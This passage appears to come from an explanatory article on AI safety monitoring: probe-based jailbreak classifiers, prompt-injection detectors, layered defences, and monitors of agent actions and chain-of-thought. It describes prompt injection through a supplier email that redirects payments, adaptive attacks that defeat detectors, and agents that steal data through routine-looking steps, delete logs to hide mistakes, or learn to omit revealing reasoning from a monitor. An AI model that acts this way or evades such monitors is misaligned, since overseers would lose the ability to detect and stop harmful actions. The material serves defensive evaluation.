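On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe let about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeed, nearly as few as a guard trained from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the guard did. The two make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores for every exchange that the probe passes on to the guard.

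### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because security staff ask similar questions, such as how a past breach happened, for legitimate reasons.

Probes that worked on short prompts failed on very long ones. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 and the other 899,900 tokens score −2, the average is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the request. Using the highest score instead would catch the request but cause false alarms. In a harmless prompt with 90,000 separate passages, even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per passage gives about a 9 per cent chance of at least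 one false alarm.

Their preferred probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is a learned weight that gives some tokens more influence. The table compares this probe with others and with Gemini models that received written instructions to classify prompts. All figures are error rates in per cent:

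| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, security questions | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 1.05 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| Preferred probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 |

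The paper's results don't support its claim that one of its probes outperformed all the language models. On a combined measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, that probe had an error of 2.50 per cent and the preferred probe 2.64, against 2.04 for Flash and 2.21 for Pro. The probes still came close to the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The probe classifies the prompts that are clear either way and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. When it passed on 8 per cent of prompts, the combined error was lower than Flash's, though the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8 per cent of average prompts to Flash would cost four times as much, so the figure presumably reflects either shorter prompts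 or a different setting.

Google uses such probes in its public Gemini services, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to block someone. If 100 of a million prompts were short attacks, the preferred probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3 per cent of its alarms would be for actual attacks.

### Comparisons from outside

Developers chose the tests for most of these results, so comparisons by other groups are valuable. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe with a moving average, a design that Anthropic researchers had published in 2025. It missed only 1.7 per cent of long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6 per cent of long harmless prompts and 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security. The 75 per cent figure seems to be based on only 61 conversations. Kramár and colleagues did not test the probe in Anthropic's current system,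 which uses every layer and a different training method.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compared their detector with seven others on four language models and ten kinds of attack. Their detector had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. It finds the stored harmless prompts closest to a new prompt at each layer of the model and tracks how those neighbours change from layer to layer. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless ones, while jailbreaks start near harmful requests and move away from them.

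Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless questions that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. Their detector caught 95 per cent of jailbreaks on Llama 2, with false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary prompts and 2 per cent of these misleading ones. Against attackers who knew the detector, it still caught 85 per cent on Vicuna. The designers measured these results themselves, on both 7-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller and older than the ones in commercial use.

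Anthropic says that activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than answers. However, Zhang and colleagues report that attackers who optimised against earlier activation-based detectors greatly reduced their detection rates. Those attackers had access to the model's weights, which Anthropic's customers do not have.

### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. In the invoice example, one supplier's email might contain an instruction to use a new bank account. Database software avoids a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so it never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model receives the employee's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts have authority.

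Detection from the email's text alone is difficult, because a message about a real change of bank details may have exactly the same wording as a fraudulent one. The difference is who wrote the message and whether the employee wanted the agent to act on it.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his open-source detector, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections, using only its handwritten text patterns. It caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler attacks without such wording.

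Trained classifiers are better at detecting reworded attacks, but they often raise false alarms on harmless text about attacks. More sensitive matching can do the same. When Munirathinam added a detector for reworded attacks, the false-alarm rate on a set of harmless prompts containing suspicious words rose from 0.9 to 3.8 per cent.

Detectors can also perform much worse on new data. One that looks for abrupt changes in writing style had a perfect score on documents its developer had generated for the test, but it caught none of the 30 attacks in a new set of 50 documents. Several detectors together caught 22 of those attacks, and the developer's figures imply two false alarms on the 20 harmless documents.

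A developer can make injection less harmful without detecting it. Munirathinam describes systems that label each piece of text by its origin, and others that apply fixed rules to every tool call. For the invoices, a simple program could allow payments only to accounts the company has already approved. It would stop the fraudulent payment even if every detector had missed the email. It would also stop a legitimate payment to a supplier that had changed banks, so a person would have to approve the new account.

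### Layers, accounts and updates

Adaptive attacks tested in 2025 overcame twelve published defences, mostly at high success rates. Kramár and colleagues say their probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The theorems described earlier show that no fast filter can work for every possible model. Developers reply that no single check has to be perfect.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of defence helped, using a sample of prompts from their human test. Attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2 per cent with an input guard added and 0.5 per cent with both guards. Not all of these prompts were designed to beat that exact combination, so a determined attacker might do better. Munirathinam also found that layers helped, in a small test. An attack that targeted only one of his detectors cut that detector's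 detection rate from 100 per cent to zero, but his full set of detectors caught all 20 altered inputs.

Developers can also act against accounts that repeatedly set off alarms. If guards catch 95 per cent of attempts and an account closes after its third alarm, an attacker has a 14 per cent chance of getting an answer before the account closes. With ten accounts, the chance is 79 per cent. The rule also has to allow for heavy users, because at a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a business with 10,000 harmless exchanges a month would set off about five false alarms on average.

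Written rules make updates easier, since developers can add a topic or a new kind of attack to the rules and generate new training data. Developers built the exchange classifier in response to weaknesses that testers had found. However, developers have to notice an attack before they can respond with an update, and the update can't undo what the attacker has already obtained.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

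An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look normal. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and uploading a file are all routine, but together they may amount to theft. A monitor that checks each action separately could miss this, and its false alarms add up. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per action, a harmless task of 200 actions has an 18 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm. A monitor that reviews the whole sequence makes one decision with more context, but it needs more computation and may decide too late. OpenAI monitors tool use by its Astra models and alerts staff during a run, while they can still stop it.

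Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this reasoning as well as the actions. If an agent deletes a log file, the action alone may not show whether it was freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, but the reasoning might. This works only if the reasoning reveals the real purpose. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of misbehaviour when the reasoning reveals it and 50 per cent when the monitor has to rely on the actions alone. It then catches about 91 per cent overall if the reasoning reveals the misbehaviour in 90 per cent of cases, but 68 per cent if the reasoning does so in only 40 per cent.

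OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor for this reason. This complicates the earlier comparison on replayed coding tasks, where the monitor flagged Astra less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If false alarms are ignored, weaker monitoring could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol. That would be a large drop, but nobody can rule it out without measuring each model's detection rate separately.

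If developers penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning triggers the monitor, the model may learn to leave out the revealing passages but continue to misbehave. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's alarms out of training. They can also plant known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts it reviews to measure how many it catches.

When to review an agent's action depends on whether the action can be undone. If each review takes 30 seconds, holding all 200 commands in a task for review would add 100 minutes. An operator could instead hold only commands that may be impossible to undo, such as payments and deletions, and review the rest while the agent continues.
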